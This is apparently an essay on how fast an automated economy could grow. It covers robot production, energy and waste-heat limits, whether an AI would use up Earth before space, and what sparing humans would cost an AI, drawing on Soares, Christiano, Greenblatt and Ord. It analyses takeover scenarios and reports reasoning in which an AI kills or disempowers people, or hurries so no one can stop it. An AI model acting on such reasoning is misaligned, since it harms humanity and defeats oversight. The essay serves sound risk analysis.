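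Most of a modern solar panel's mass helps it survive outdoors for decades. Binder designs a panel to last one year. It is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and unrolls over the ground. Including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would take about ten days to produce as much energy as was used to make it. After accounting for the factories and supply-chain delays, Binder finds that power could double in ten days to a month.

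This agrees quite well with the biological comparison, although the two arguments are unrelated. But both describe what may be possible after a great deal of engineering. The film panels use solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale, and Binder's limit applies only to energy. Robots and chips have longer supply chains, which he thinks could plausibly slow growth more.

### How fast factories make robots now

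Actual robot production grows much more slowly. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that production doubles about every three years on average, with large differences between types of robot.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
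| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The fast growth of humanoids is a poor guide to the future, since most buyers want them for research or marketing. The slow growth of robotic arms is also a poor guide, because today's arms can do only some of the work people do. A robot able to do most manual jobs would be in far greater demand.

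Wars offer a better comparison. During the Second World War, American production of fighter planes multiplied by 2.8 each year and tank production by almost 4.5, so fighter output doubled about every eight months and tank output about every six. This was partly because car factories switched to making weapons. As Woodcock pointed out about industry in space, a single sector can grow very quickly by drawing on all the others, but the whole economy can't grow that way.

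Denain and Rivière also looked at which robot parts would run out first. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about three million of the planetary type a year, and a humanoid needs six, so that is enough for 500,000 robots a year. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and suppliers could increase production 10 to 30 times if demand soared. New factories take at best six to nine months to build in China, and two years or more in most Western countries.

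If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Binder's model has about 20 million robots in use after four years. The two forecasts are compatible if production reaches the higher range. However, Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they don't account for robots building robots, so their figures support a slow start but don't show how fast growth would be later.

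### Objections and replies

Many people expect governments to slow such growth with planning rules, environmental limits or a ban on robots. Binder replies that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would be very profitable, so any country that refused would fall behind those that allowed it. That makes a permanent worldwide ban difficult, but it doesn't rule out long delays. Regulation would constrain an AI acting against people's wishes only if people could enforce it.

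A more technical objection is that some tasks may be hard or impossible to automate. *Moravec's paradox* is the observation that physical skills are often harder for machines than reasoning. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds this into a growth model by assuming that at least one essential physical task is extremely costly or impossible to automate. Output then can't grow without limit unless people do more of that task or each unit of it becomes ever more valuable. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that forecasts of fast progress rarely specify which problems in robotics AI would have to solve.

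Binder thinks the hardware is already good enough. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through robots, so on this view the missing part was AI that could control them. If people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before workers ran short. Output could grow 60-fold only if people were needed for no more than one task in 60. A few tasks that were hard to automate would therefore barely affect growth in the first years but could stop it later.

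Raw materials might also run short. Another reader of Davidson and Hadshar's essay objected that raw material prices would soar as soon as robots made labour cheap. But mining accounts for only about 1% of American output, so even large increases in its costs would slow growth very little. Oil is the main exception. Binder expects cheap reserves to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and burning enough coal and gas to replace oil would greatly damage the climate.

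Solar power would also face material shortages. Binder's film panels would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, five times the world's present energy use. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and other designs could probably do without caesium. Tin would run short near 1,000 terawatts. Covering all land with panels would take 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, over three times the known resources, but builders could use aluminium for much of the wiring.

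On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that his work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This is fair, because the tables show how fast an automated economy could grow if its owners wanted it to, and whether they would want that depends on politics and competition. An AI that wanted as many machines as possible would want that growth, so for such an AI the physical limits matter most.

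### How far growth on Earth can go

Those limits are surprisingly close. By the figures in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, the world uses 633 exajoules of energy a year, or about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Earth absorbs 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Energy use would reach 1% of this after

log₂(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 2 × 10¹³) ≈ 5.9

doublings, and all of it after 12.6.

Binder's panels would deliver about 40 watts per square metre on average in a sunny place. Reaching even 1%, or 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, would therefore take about 30 million square kilometres of them, the area of Africa. Covering all land would provide about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts if everywhere were equally sunny. That is 300 times present energy use, or just over eight doublings. Producing more solar power than that would require covering the oceans or collecting sunlight in space.

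Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion humanoid robots if each used as little power as a human body. The robots alone would use 10¹⁶ watts, more than Binder's panels could supply from all the land on Earth, leaving no power for the factories.

Nuclear fusion could supply energy without covering the land. The oceans contain enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, to last about 25 billion years at the present rate of energy use. If consumption doubled every year, the deuterium would last 34 years, and the Earth would become too hot long before it ran out.

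Almost all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose it only by radiating it into space. Since radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, the warming is roughly

ΔT = T × [(1 + f)^(1/4) − 1]

where T is the present average surface temperature, about 288 kelvin, and f is the added heat as a share of the sunlight absorbed. This assumes that the atmosphere keeps trapping heat in the same proportion. Water vapour and melting ice would probably make the warming worse.

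The table applies the formula to energy from fusion, fission or fossil fuels, all of which add heat to what the Sun supplies. It leaves out the warming from carbon dioxide. The fourth column assumes that world energy use grows by 2.1% a year, its average from 1964 to 2024. The last column assumes that the first doubling takes four years, the second two years and each later one a single year, as in Binder's faster estimates.

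| Doublings from today | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming from waste heat | Years at past growth | Years in an automated economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 0.01 °C | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.1% | 0.8 °C | 190 | 10 |
| 9 | 8.5% | 6 °C | 290 | 13 |
| 12.6 | 100% | 54 °C | 410 | 17 |
| 13.4 | 180% | 85 °C | 430 | 17 |

In the last row, the average surface temperature reaches 100 °C, which *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* calls the "Kelvin limit". UC San Diego's *Outer Limits Diminishing Resources* reports a similar calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, in which growth at past rates brings the surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Murphy uses the calculation to show that past growth can't continue, and doesn't expect the surface to get that hot. At past rates, people would have centuries to change course. If a fully automated economy doubled every year,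 waste heat would go from warming the surface by less than a degree to bringing it to 100 °C in about seven and a half years.

Solar power on the ground heats the planet less than nuclear power does, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity releases three kilowatts of heat for each kilowatt of electricity it supplies, including the heat released when the electricity is used. A 20% efficient solar panel needs five kilowatts of sunlight to supply the same kilowatt. If the panel absorbs 95% of the light and the bare ground absorbed 80%, the panel adds only 0.75 kilowatts of heat. By this estimate, covering all land with panels would warm the Earth by about 3 °C before feedbacks, whereas producing the same electricity from nuclear power would warm it by 10 °C.

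Rising heat would harm living things before it stopped machines. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) models planets where energy use keeps growing exponentially, and describes damage to the biosphere followed by the loss of liquid water. The chips in SpaceX's planned satellites are meant to run at 97 °C, but they need cooler surroundings to carry away their heat. Unless it refrigerated them, an AI that relied on such chips would have to stop after about 13 doublings from today, shortly before the average surface temperature reached 100 °C. Even if its machines could work in surroundings of 150 °C, the formula would allow only about one more doubling.

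## Whether to expand on Earth before leaving

An automated economy on Earth could double about 13 times before waste heat stopped its machines, but the heat would seriously endanger people well before then. Whether an AI would heat the Earth this much before going to space depends on how much time expanding here first would save.

### The nearest resources

People who expect an AI to use up the Earth before expanding into space often point to how mining works now. The asteroid belt contains far more metal than anyone will ever dig up in Australia, yet companies mine Australia rather than the asteroids. Better technology would not necessarily change this, because an AI that found space travel easier than we do would also find it easier to build strip mines and solar farms. On this view, it would turn to space only once the Earth was so depleted that distant resources were easier to get, and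 by then too little would remain for people to live on.

Most Australian iron ore is shipped thousands of kilometres to steel mills in China, even though China has ore of its own. Buyers care about the cost of a resource where they will use it, and asteroid metal is expensive because the buyers are all on Earth. An AI with factories in the asteroid belt would use the metal there, so its choice of where to expand would depend on where machines can make more machines fastest.

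Another reply is that an AI can go to space and use the Earth at the same time. It would have to prioritize only if the two projects competed for resources, and a few rocket launches take very little from the world's industry. This is a good answer to the claim that an AI would put off going to space, but it gives no reason to think people on Earth would be safe. *If Anyone Builds It* uses the same point as a warning, noting that people destroy chimpanzee habitat even though they have plenty of land elsewhere, because they can have both.

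In the *Transcript* of an interview with the podcast Bankless, a host asks Yudkowsky why an AI couldn't blast off and leave us alone. Yudkowsky replies that it could if it wanted to, but that it could colonise the universe "slightly earlier" by first consuming the readily accessible energy on the Earth's surface. This is the weaker version of the expansion claim, in which growing on Earth first is faster but not necessary. The time saved depends on how far behind a seed in space would start and how fast it would grow.

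### The head start

The head start is the number of doublings a seed in space needs to match the industry that already exists on Earth. For a seed of 100 tonnes and a round figure of 10 billion tonnes of machinery on Earth, it is

log₂(10,000,000,000 / 100) ≈ 27

That would take 27 years if the seed doubled every year, a little over two years if it doubled every month, and about four weeks if it doubled every day.

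The real amount of machinery is probably somewhat smaller. *Critical Review of Climate and Resource Costs and Benefits of Machinery* (Hertwich, Liu and Jiang, 2025) puts the world's machinery and equipment at about 5 billion tonnes in 2016. All material in use, including buildings and roads, came to 1,100 billion tonnes.

| First shipment | Machinery on Earth | Doublings needed | Doubling yearly | Doubling monthly | Doubling daily |
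|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | 10 billion tonnes | 26.6 | 27 years | 2.2 years | 27 days |
| 100 tonnes | 5 billion tonnes | 25.6 | 26 years | 2.1 years | 26 days |
| 1 million tonnes | 10 billion tonnes | 13.3 | 13 years | 1.1 years | 13 days |
| 1 million tonnes | 5 billion tonnes | 12.3 | 12 years | 1 year | 12 days |

Other estimates hardly change the result. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Material and Carbon Footprints of Machinery Capital*, calculated that building the machinery in use in 2019 took 7.3 billion tonnes of metal. This figure includes vehicles, as well as metal used in production that didn't end up in the machines. van Engelenburg, Berrill and colleagues (2026), in *Material circularity strategies in the stock-flow-service nexus*, estimate that the world has 81 tonnes of material in use per person, 97.5% of it in buildings and transport infrastructure.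 The other 2.5% comes to about 16 billion tonnes of machinery, vehicles, power equipment, furniture and appliances. A 100-tonne seed would need 26 or 27 doublings to match these two totals, and 33 to match all buildings and transport infrastructure as well.

Shipping a million tonnes to the Moon instead of 100 would save 13 doublings. But landing that much would require putting almost 10 million tonnes into low Earth orbit, which would take SpaceX more than 4,000 years at its recent rate. If industry on the Moon doubled every year, the larger shipment would be worth waiting for only if it could be ready within 13 years, or within 13 months if industry doubled every month.

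Earth's industry will also keep growing while the seed catches up. By Jiang and colleagues' figures, the metal used to build the world's machinery rose from 3.3 billion tonnes in 2000 to 7.3 billion in 2019, a doubling time of about 17 years. In rich countries, at least 80% of investment in machinery only replaces old machines. If Earth's industry kept doubling every 17 years, a lunar industry that doubled every year would need 27 years to catch up instead of 26. But if an automated economy on Earth also doubled every year, the lunar industry could not start to catch up until Earth's growth slowed. If Earth's growth slowed after 13 doublings, the lunar industry would catch up after about 39 years in total.

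Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) does a similar calculation in dollars. It imagines an AI company that acquires $1 trillion of factories and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. After nine doublings the company would have $512 trillion, so it could overtake the rest of the world in nine months if its capital doubled every month. The essay considers such fast growth unlikely immediately after AI matches human abilities, and estimates a doubling time of about a year. A later note calls faster growth more plausible, because the company's AI might by then be much more capable than humans. The company needs only nine doublings because it starts with 1/400 of the rest of the world's capital, whereas a 100-tonne seed has only one 50-millionth of the mass of Earth's machinery.

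### When waiting saves time

Suppose an AI plans to send one shipment to space and wants the industry there to reach a certain size as soon as possible. It can ship a small seed now, or let industry on Earth grow first and ship a larger one later. If it waits t years, the total time until it reaches its target is

T = t + d_S × log₂[M* / (f × M × 2^(t/d_E))]

Here M is the mass of Earth's industry today, d_E is its doubling time, f is the fraction of it that the AI ships, d_S is the doubling time in space and M* is the target. Separating out the effect of waiting gives

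T = d_S × log₂[M* / (f × M)] + t × (1 − d_S/d_E)

The first term is the time needed if the shipment leaves at once. The second term is negative only if d_E is shorter than d_S, so waiting helps only while industry doubles faster on Earth than it would in space. The journey takes the same time whenever the shipment leaves, so it doesn't affect the choice.

For example, suppose the AI ships one part in 50 million of Earth's machinery, which is 100 of today's 5 billion tonnes. Its target is 5 trillion tonnes of machinery, a thousand times what Earth has now. The table compares an industry that doubles every year on Earth and every two years in space with one whose doubling times are reversed.

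| Years waited | Shipment if Earth is faster (tonnes) | Total years | Shipment if space is faster (tonnes) | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 71 | 100 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 67 | 400 | 37.5 |
| 8 | 25,600 | 63 | 1,600 | 39.5 |
| 12 | 409,600 | 59 | 6,400 | 41.5 |

If industry takes half as long to double on Earth as in space, each year of waiting to leave means reaching the target size one year earlier. If it takes half as long to double in space, each year of waiting means reaching the target six months later. If the doubling times are the same, the departure date makes no difference.

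Apart from the cost of the journey, closeness matters only if it affects how fast industry grows. Earth's rich ores, air, water and nearby suppliers would probably help industry double faster at first, but the advantage might later shift to space. Binder found that energy is the tightest bottleneck for an automated economy with current technology, and a solar panel in orbit can receive up to eight times as much sunlight as one on the ground. Once an industry in space could make all its own parts, it might therefore double faster than one on Earth.

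Growth on Earth also has limits, and once it stops, waiting longer saves no time. Waiting through n doublings takes n × d_E years and saves n × d_S years of growth in space. With 13 doublings available, an AI could save at most 13 × (d_S − d_E) years, or 13 years in the example where Earth is faster. The first six doublings would save six of those years and bring energy use to about 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The other seven would save seven more years but would make the planet uninhabitable.

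Expanding on Earth first would save less time if industry grew much faster both on Earth and in space. If it doubled every month on Earth and every two months in space, completing all 13 doublings on Earth before leaving would save only 13 months.

The formula leaves out parts imported from Earth. A space industry that always needs them can't keep growing faster than the factories and launch sites that supply it. To keep such an industry growing exponentially, the AI would have to keep expanding industry on Earth, so the expansion claim would be true.

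Delivering the imports would be harder than making them. A lunar industry with 96% closure that doubled from 2.5 to 5 billion tonnes in two years would need to import 50 million tonnes of parts a year. That is about 7% of the metal that went into new machinery in 2019, by Jiang and colleagues' estimate, though the comparison understates how hard the parts would be to make, since they would include chips and precision parts. But landing them on the Moon would mean putting almost 500 million tonnes a year into low Earth orbit, roughly 200,000 times SpaceX's recent rate.

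A larger seed might also double faster than a small one, because it could include more kinds of machines. The machine that prints the finest patterns on chips weighs 180 tonnes, too much for a 100-tonne seed, but a 25,600-tonne shipment could carry several, along with much of the equipment needed to maintain them. The formula leaves out this reason to wait. However, Earth's industry already weighs about 200,000 times as much as that shipment. The AI would need about 2,500 Starship flights to launch the shipment, but not a large expansion of industry as a whole.

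### Doing both at once

An AI could start sending industry to space while still expanding on Earth. Launching 100 tonnes of machinery and its landers to the Moon would cost about $3.5 billion at today's prices, or about a hundred-thousandth of the $400 trillion of physical capital in Forethought's calculation. If an automated economy of that size doubled every year, diverting that much from its growth would delay it by about seven minutes. Even if the machines cost a hundred times as much to develop and build as to launch, the delay would be about 11 hours.

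An AI that didn't know where industry would grow faster could therefore send a seed at once and keep expanding on Earth. If industry grew faster in space, the early seed would reach the target on its own. If it grew faster on Earth, the AI could send a much larger shipment later. In the example above, the early seed would then contribute only about 1.5% of the final industry, but sending it would have used almost no resources and shown whether the machines worked.

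A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that anyone who can build self-copying industry in space can presumably build it on Earth too, and that anyone with rivals would start immediately. The commenter compares waiting a year during such fast growth to the United States choosing not to grow its economy for a century. The post's author replies that a weaker competitor might still put its effort into space, because no economy confined to Earth could compete with a Dyson swarm.

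Both points seem right, and together they count against the idea that an AI would leave the Earth alone because space has more to offer. The abundance of space gives it a reason to send a seed early, but no reason to stop expanding on Earth. It would need another reason to do that, such as concern for people or fear of how they might respond.

### The seven cases compared

The cases differ mainly in how long industry in space would depend on Earth.

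| Case | Seed sent from Earth | Doubling time | Imported parts | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres in orbit | None, as satellites arrive finished | None of their own | Everything | First-seed and supply, and expansion far beyond a few terawatts |
| NASA's 1980 factory | 100 tonnes | 2 years | 4–10% of new equipment, as the team recommended | First-seed and supply, and expansion only if imports keep growing for decades |
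| Metzger's plan | 7.7 tonnes at first, 12–41 in all | 1 year | Mostly electronics, falling to nothing by year 12 | First-seed, and supply for a decade or two |
| SpaceX's lunar factories | Not specified | Not specified | Chips, about 1% of each satellite | First-seed and supply, and expansion at 1,000 terawatts a year |
| Jensen's asteroid robots | One rocket load, at most 17 tonnes | 9 days at first, then growth slows | 1–5% of equipment | First-seed and supply |
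| Dismantling Mercury | Perhaps 100 tonnes, growing to 8,900–500,000 before the 31 years begin | 8.5 months | Practically none | First-seed |
| Automated economy on Earth | None, as about 5 billion tonnes already exist | About 1 year, after a slower start | None | The weaker expansion claim, if industry grows faster here than in space |

The estimated doubling time for Earth is more reliable than those for space because only it is based on records of real industries. The table therefore can't show that industry would grow faster in space, even where it lists a shorter doubling time there.

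If the plans worked and parts never ran short, NASA's factory would take about 51 years to match the amount of machinery on Earth today. Metzger's faster plan would take about 29 years: 12 to reach 40,000 tonnes, then 17 of doubling every year. An automated economy on Earth would start with that much machinery.

### Claiming space before a rival does

The rule for when to leave assumes that the resources in space will still be available later. If several countries or AIs are competing, a rival might take them first. Forethought asks whether one country could dominate the world by seizing unclaimed resources, particularly the sunlight that misses the Earth.

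Whether space resources would make a leading country more dominant depends on how countries divide them. If every country claims a share in proportion to its economy, a country with 60% of the world's output gets 60% of the solar system and is no more dominant than before. But this division could still make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose better technology gives one country 90% of world output for a while. If everyone stayed on Earth, the others would catch up once the leader ran out of new technology to discover. If the leader claimed 90% of the solar system first, the others could copy its technology but not recover their share of the resources.

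The exception is a winner-takes-all race, in which a modest lead lets one side seize nearly everything. Forethought finds this plausible but leaves it unsettled. It could happen through exponential growth. Suppose two countries send seeds in proportion to their shares of world output, 60% and 40%, and both seeds double at the same rate. If they start together, the ratio stays at 1.5 to 1. If the larger country starts three doublings earlier, its industry becomes 12 times as large as the other's, or 92% of the total. At the doubling time in the Mercury calculation, that is a lead of about two years. A country with 10% of world output could likewise draw level with the other 90% by starting a little over three doublings earlier.

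*3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that such a lead would be expensive to overcome. In the post's model, a first set of solar collectors grows about 80-fold in four years, so if one country or company spent $500 million to start a Dyson swarm, a rival that noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. The leader could also shade the rival's collectors by building closer to the Sun, up to the point where the heat became too great. The post puts the chance that someone could disguise the first stages as asteroid mining at only about 20%, and suggests that the disguise wouldn't work for long.

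The commenter who expects anyone with rivals to start immediately agrees that a one-year lead would be decisive, and for that reason doubts that such a gap would open between groups that already have the technology. Another commenter, who apparently wrote Forethought's essay, guesses that growth on Earth could settle the contest before anyone needed to go to space. This is possible even if industry on Earth can double only 13 more times, because a group four doublings ahead of an otherwise equal rival would have 16 times as much industry.

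An AI with rivals has a reason to send a seed early, even if industry grows faster on Earth, because a rival might otherwise reach space first. The same risk is also a reason to grow quickly on Earth, because a larger industry could send more seeds and defend what they claimed. An AI that already controlled the Earth would have no rivals, so it could decide when to leave by comparing growth rates.

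## What sparing the Earth would cost an AI

An AI that controlled the Earth could still decide to leave it habitable. If it cared about people even slightly, or expected some reward for sparing them, its decision would depend on how much it would have to give up.

### Why an indifferent AI would take everything

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI with no interest in people can take both the Sun and the biosphere, and will use the energy in living things whenever they hold more than it takes to extract. Extra energy early on would speed up its thinking, its inventions or its space probes, so it could reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of reach.

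Soares says, from memory, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. That is about right for land. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release about 2 × 10²² joules. This is over 30 times the world's yearly energy use, so it could help a young industry. But the Earth absorbs that much energy from sunlight in two days, and the Sun emits that much in about 50 microseconds.

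Soares also argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a rival. He thinks it would be easier to kill them than to watch them closely enough to prevent this. One commenter disagrees, arguing that even several AI guards for every person would use little energy compared with a human body.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that the argument needs numbers. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. In his view, the energy in the biosphere hardly matters, and sparing people would mainly slow the AI's growth, because growing as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill many of them as a side effect. Christiano expects a delay of "more like a month than a year".

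If an AI would give up that little by sparing the Earth, even a very weak preference about people could decide what happens to them. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on protecting nature and many other things that do them no good.

Soares answers that the essay is only about an AI that doesn't care at all. He treats whether an AI would care a little as a separate question, and thinks making it do so is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He also thinks an AI that cared about something like people might replace them with a version it liked better. Soares does not dispute Christiano's estimate of how much an AI would give up by sparing the Earth, so their main disagreement is about what an AI would want.

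### What a delay costs in galaxies

The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant galaxies keep passing out of reach of anything that leaves the Earth, even at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the region still within reach has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. Each year the radius shrinks by about one light year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is

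3 × 1 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion

or about one part in 5 billion, as Ord puts it. That is about three galaxies a year. Freethink's *94% of the universe's galaxies are permanently beyond our reach* gives a similar loss of about 160 billion stars a year, enough for one large galaxy. Slower spacecraft could reach fewer galaxies, but the share lost each year would be much the same at any speed above 2% of the speed of light.

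The table uses Ord's rounded figure to compare a month's delay with the longer delays calculated for industry in space. The last column gives the same share of the world's yearly output in dollars, assuming that output is $100 trillion.

| Reason for the delay | Length | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Same share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's guess for keeping the Earth livable | 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | $1,700 |
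| Stopping after six doublings on Earth instead of 13, if industry doubles yearly here and every two years in space | 7 years | 1 in 700 million | $140,000 |
| Using only a 100-tonne seed that doubles yearly | 26 years | 1 in 190 million | $520,000 |
| Using only a 100-tonne seed that doubles every two years | 51 years | 1 in 100 million | $1 million |

A month's delay falls well within Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth, which corresponds to delays of two days to five years. An AI that gave up Earth's industry altogether would lose 300 to 600 times as much as it would from a month's delay, but that is still only about a hundred-millionth of what it could reach.

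An AI that never left the solar system would lose a similar share by waiting. The Sun should shine for about another 5 billion years, so a year's delay would waste about one part in 5 billion of its remaining light.

Ord concludes that there is little reason to rush. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster, or a successful launch more likely, by one part in 5 billion. An AI could keep improving its designs while its factories stood idle, so it might lose nothing by pausing.

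### Shelters or a living planet

Ryan Greenblatt makes similar estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industry by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually obtain. This agrees with Ord's figures, by which a year's delay would lose it a fifth of a billionth.

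However, an AI could keep people alive without sparing the Earth. In Greenblatt's example, the AI expands industry at full speed until it can build shelters, moves everyone into them, and then boils the oceans. The AI has to pause industry only while it moves people. Moving 8 billion people in a month would mean moving about 270 million a day, around 20 times as many as airlines carry now.

Once people were in shelters, supporting them would take a small share of the energy used by an industry that large. If growing one person's food under lamps took 10 kilowatts, feeding everyone would take 80 terawatts, or four times the world's present energy use. An industry near the Earth's waste-heat limit would use about 1,500 times as much as feeding everyone would.

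Preserving the Earth itself would take longer, because more of the growth would have to happen in space. In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that this would delay an AI by less than three years, and probably by less than one. The example in the table gives a delay of seven years. For the delay to be under a year, industry could take at most about seven weeks longer to double in space than on Earth. Greenblatt's estimate therefore assumes either very fast growth or an industry that grows almost as fast in space as on Earth.

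An AI would use the fewest resources by scanning people's brains and running digital copies of them, which Greenblatt thinks might take only about a trillionth of its resources. Many people would regard this as death, and so does he unless the people scanned agree to it or would accept it on reflection.

After the initial delay, an intergalactic AI would give up almost nothing by leaving people the Sun. Ord estimates that at least 10²¹ stars are within reach. Losing the Sun would matter more to an AI confined to the solar system, but Yudkowsky's figure implies that it could keep the Earth in daylight by giving up about half a billionth of the Sun's output.

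### How much an AI would have to care

Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. It might care about them a little, or it might expect others, such as aliens it met later, to reward it for sparing them. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that people survive the industrial expansion for this reason.

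If an AI takes over, Redwood Research's notes put the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people at 25%, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Both estimates allow for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want rapid growth. Other causes, such as the takeover itself, raise the total chance of extinction to about 25%. Greenblatt later raised the estimate for mass deaths from industrial expansion from 25% to about 35%.

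A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objects that a tiny share of the universe is still an enormous amount. By Freethink's figure, an AI that delays by a month loses about 13 billion stars. The commenter compares the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and who therefore spends the whole budget on peaches rather than 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI might slightly prefer that people survive but want the extra stars more.

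Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. He thinks this is quite natural, since most people wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain another galaxy. But he agrees that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would not spare people. So even though sparing them would take only a small share of an AI's resources, the AI would do it only if it valued them enough to give up billions of stars, and Ord's arithmetic can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

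### When a month becomes expensive

A month costs little if nobody else can use it to get ahead. Suppose two AIs have equally large industries that double at the same rate, and one of them pauses for 30 days to move people into shelters. If they later divide the resources of space in proportion to their industries, the AI that paused gets less than half:

| Doubling time | Rival's industry after the pause, compared with the other's | Share for the AI that paused |
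|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.06 times as large | 49% |
| 1 month | Twice as large | 33% |
| 1 week | About 20 times as large | 5% |
| 1 day | About a billion times as large | A billionth |

Faster growth would probably shorten the delay needed to spare people, but it would also make an AI in a race fall further behind with each day of delay. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano calls conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. Rivals could also agree to pause together so that none falls behind. Greenblatt therefore counts competition as a danger only if the AIs fail to coordinate and any one of them would lose a substantial share by sparing people.

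Impatience could make delay expensive even for an AI without rivals. If an AI discounts the future at a yearly rate r, a delay of t years multiplies the value of everything that comes later by

e^(−rt)

If an AI discounts the future at 3% a year, it loses 0.25% of the future's value by waiting a month, about 150 million times as much as it loses in galaxies. Greenblatt suggests that a small motive to spare the Earth might fail if a month's delay lost the AI much more than one millionth of that value. A discount rate of 0.0012% a year is enough to make the loss one millionth.

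An impatient AI would also care less about distant galaxies and more about what it could use soon, including the Earth. If it discounted the future at 3% a year, having something in a thousand years would be worth less than a trillionth as much to it as having the same thing now. But Redwood Research points out in its notes that such an AI would have less to gain from taking over, since a takeover takes time, and more reason to accept a deal offered by people.

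An AI that was not yet secure would have a different reason to hurry. If a month's delay added a one-in-a-million chance that someone would stop it, its expected loss from that risk would be 60,000 times its loss from the galaxies lost to the delay. Christiano thinks a weak AI might kill many people because it couldn't otherwise be sure they were harmless, or to carry out a threat. He expects a very powerful AI to be able to protect itself with much less than a trillionth of its resources.

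But killing people could also be risky for an AI whose hold on power is insecure. Greenblatt suggests that sparing them might help it keep human allies for a time. He estimates that, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

Greenblatt adds that an AI might never get around to sparing people. Human organisations rarely carry out tiny tasks that need few resources but are unrelated to their main work, though he thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might do better.

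### Whether people would fight back

John Clark Levin, commenting on Greenblatt's estimates, doubts that billions of people would do nothing while industrial growth killed them. If they saw that the oceans were going to boil, they would fight back, and either defeat the AI before it became too strong or give it a reason to exterminate them.

Levin argues that people would die merely as a by-product only if the AI disempowered them almost instantly and cared just enough to do this without killing them, but too little to mind killing billions afterwards. He therefore expects either few deaths or nearly total extinction. If an AI took over, he expects it would kill about 89% of people on average, compared with Greenblatt's estimate of 50%.

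People might not see the danger in time. An AI could gain control gradually, through institutions that people trusted, and avoid violence because it would provoke a response. In the calculation for an automated economy, waste heat warms the Earth by 6 °C only after industry's energy use has doubled nine times, to about 500 times today's level. By then, machines would run almost all industry. People would have to resist much earlier, perhaps when factories began to take their land, but many might still be profiting from the growth.

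Another answer is that a sufficiently powerful AI could prevent people from fighting without killing them, by controlling weapons, communications and factories. This would take few resources if Christiano is right about how little the AI would need to protect itself. Levin's objection is strongest for an AI that can threaten people but not control them. Such an AI would also lose the most by waiting.

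### Two scenarios in which Earth comes first

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story of an AI takeover in Part II of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The story begins when a company called Galvanic finishes training an AI called Sable, according to SuperSummary's study guide of the same title. Sable has a strong reason to want more computers because it performs better the more machines it runs on, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video retelling.

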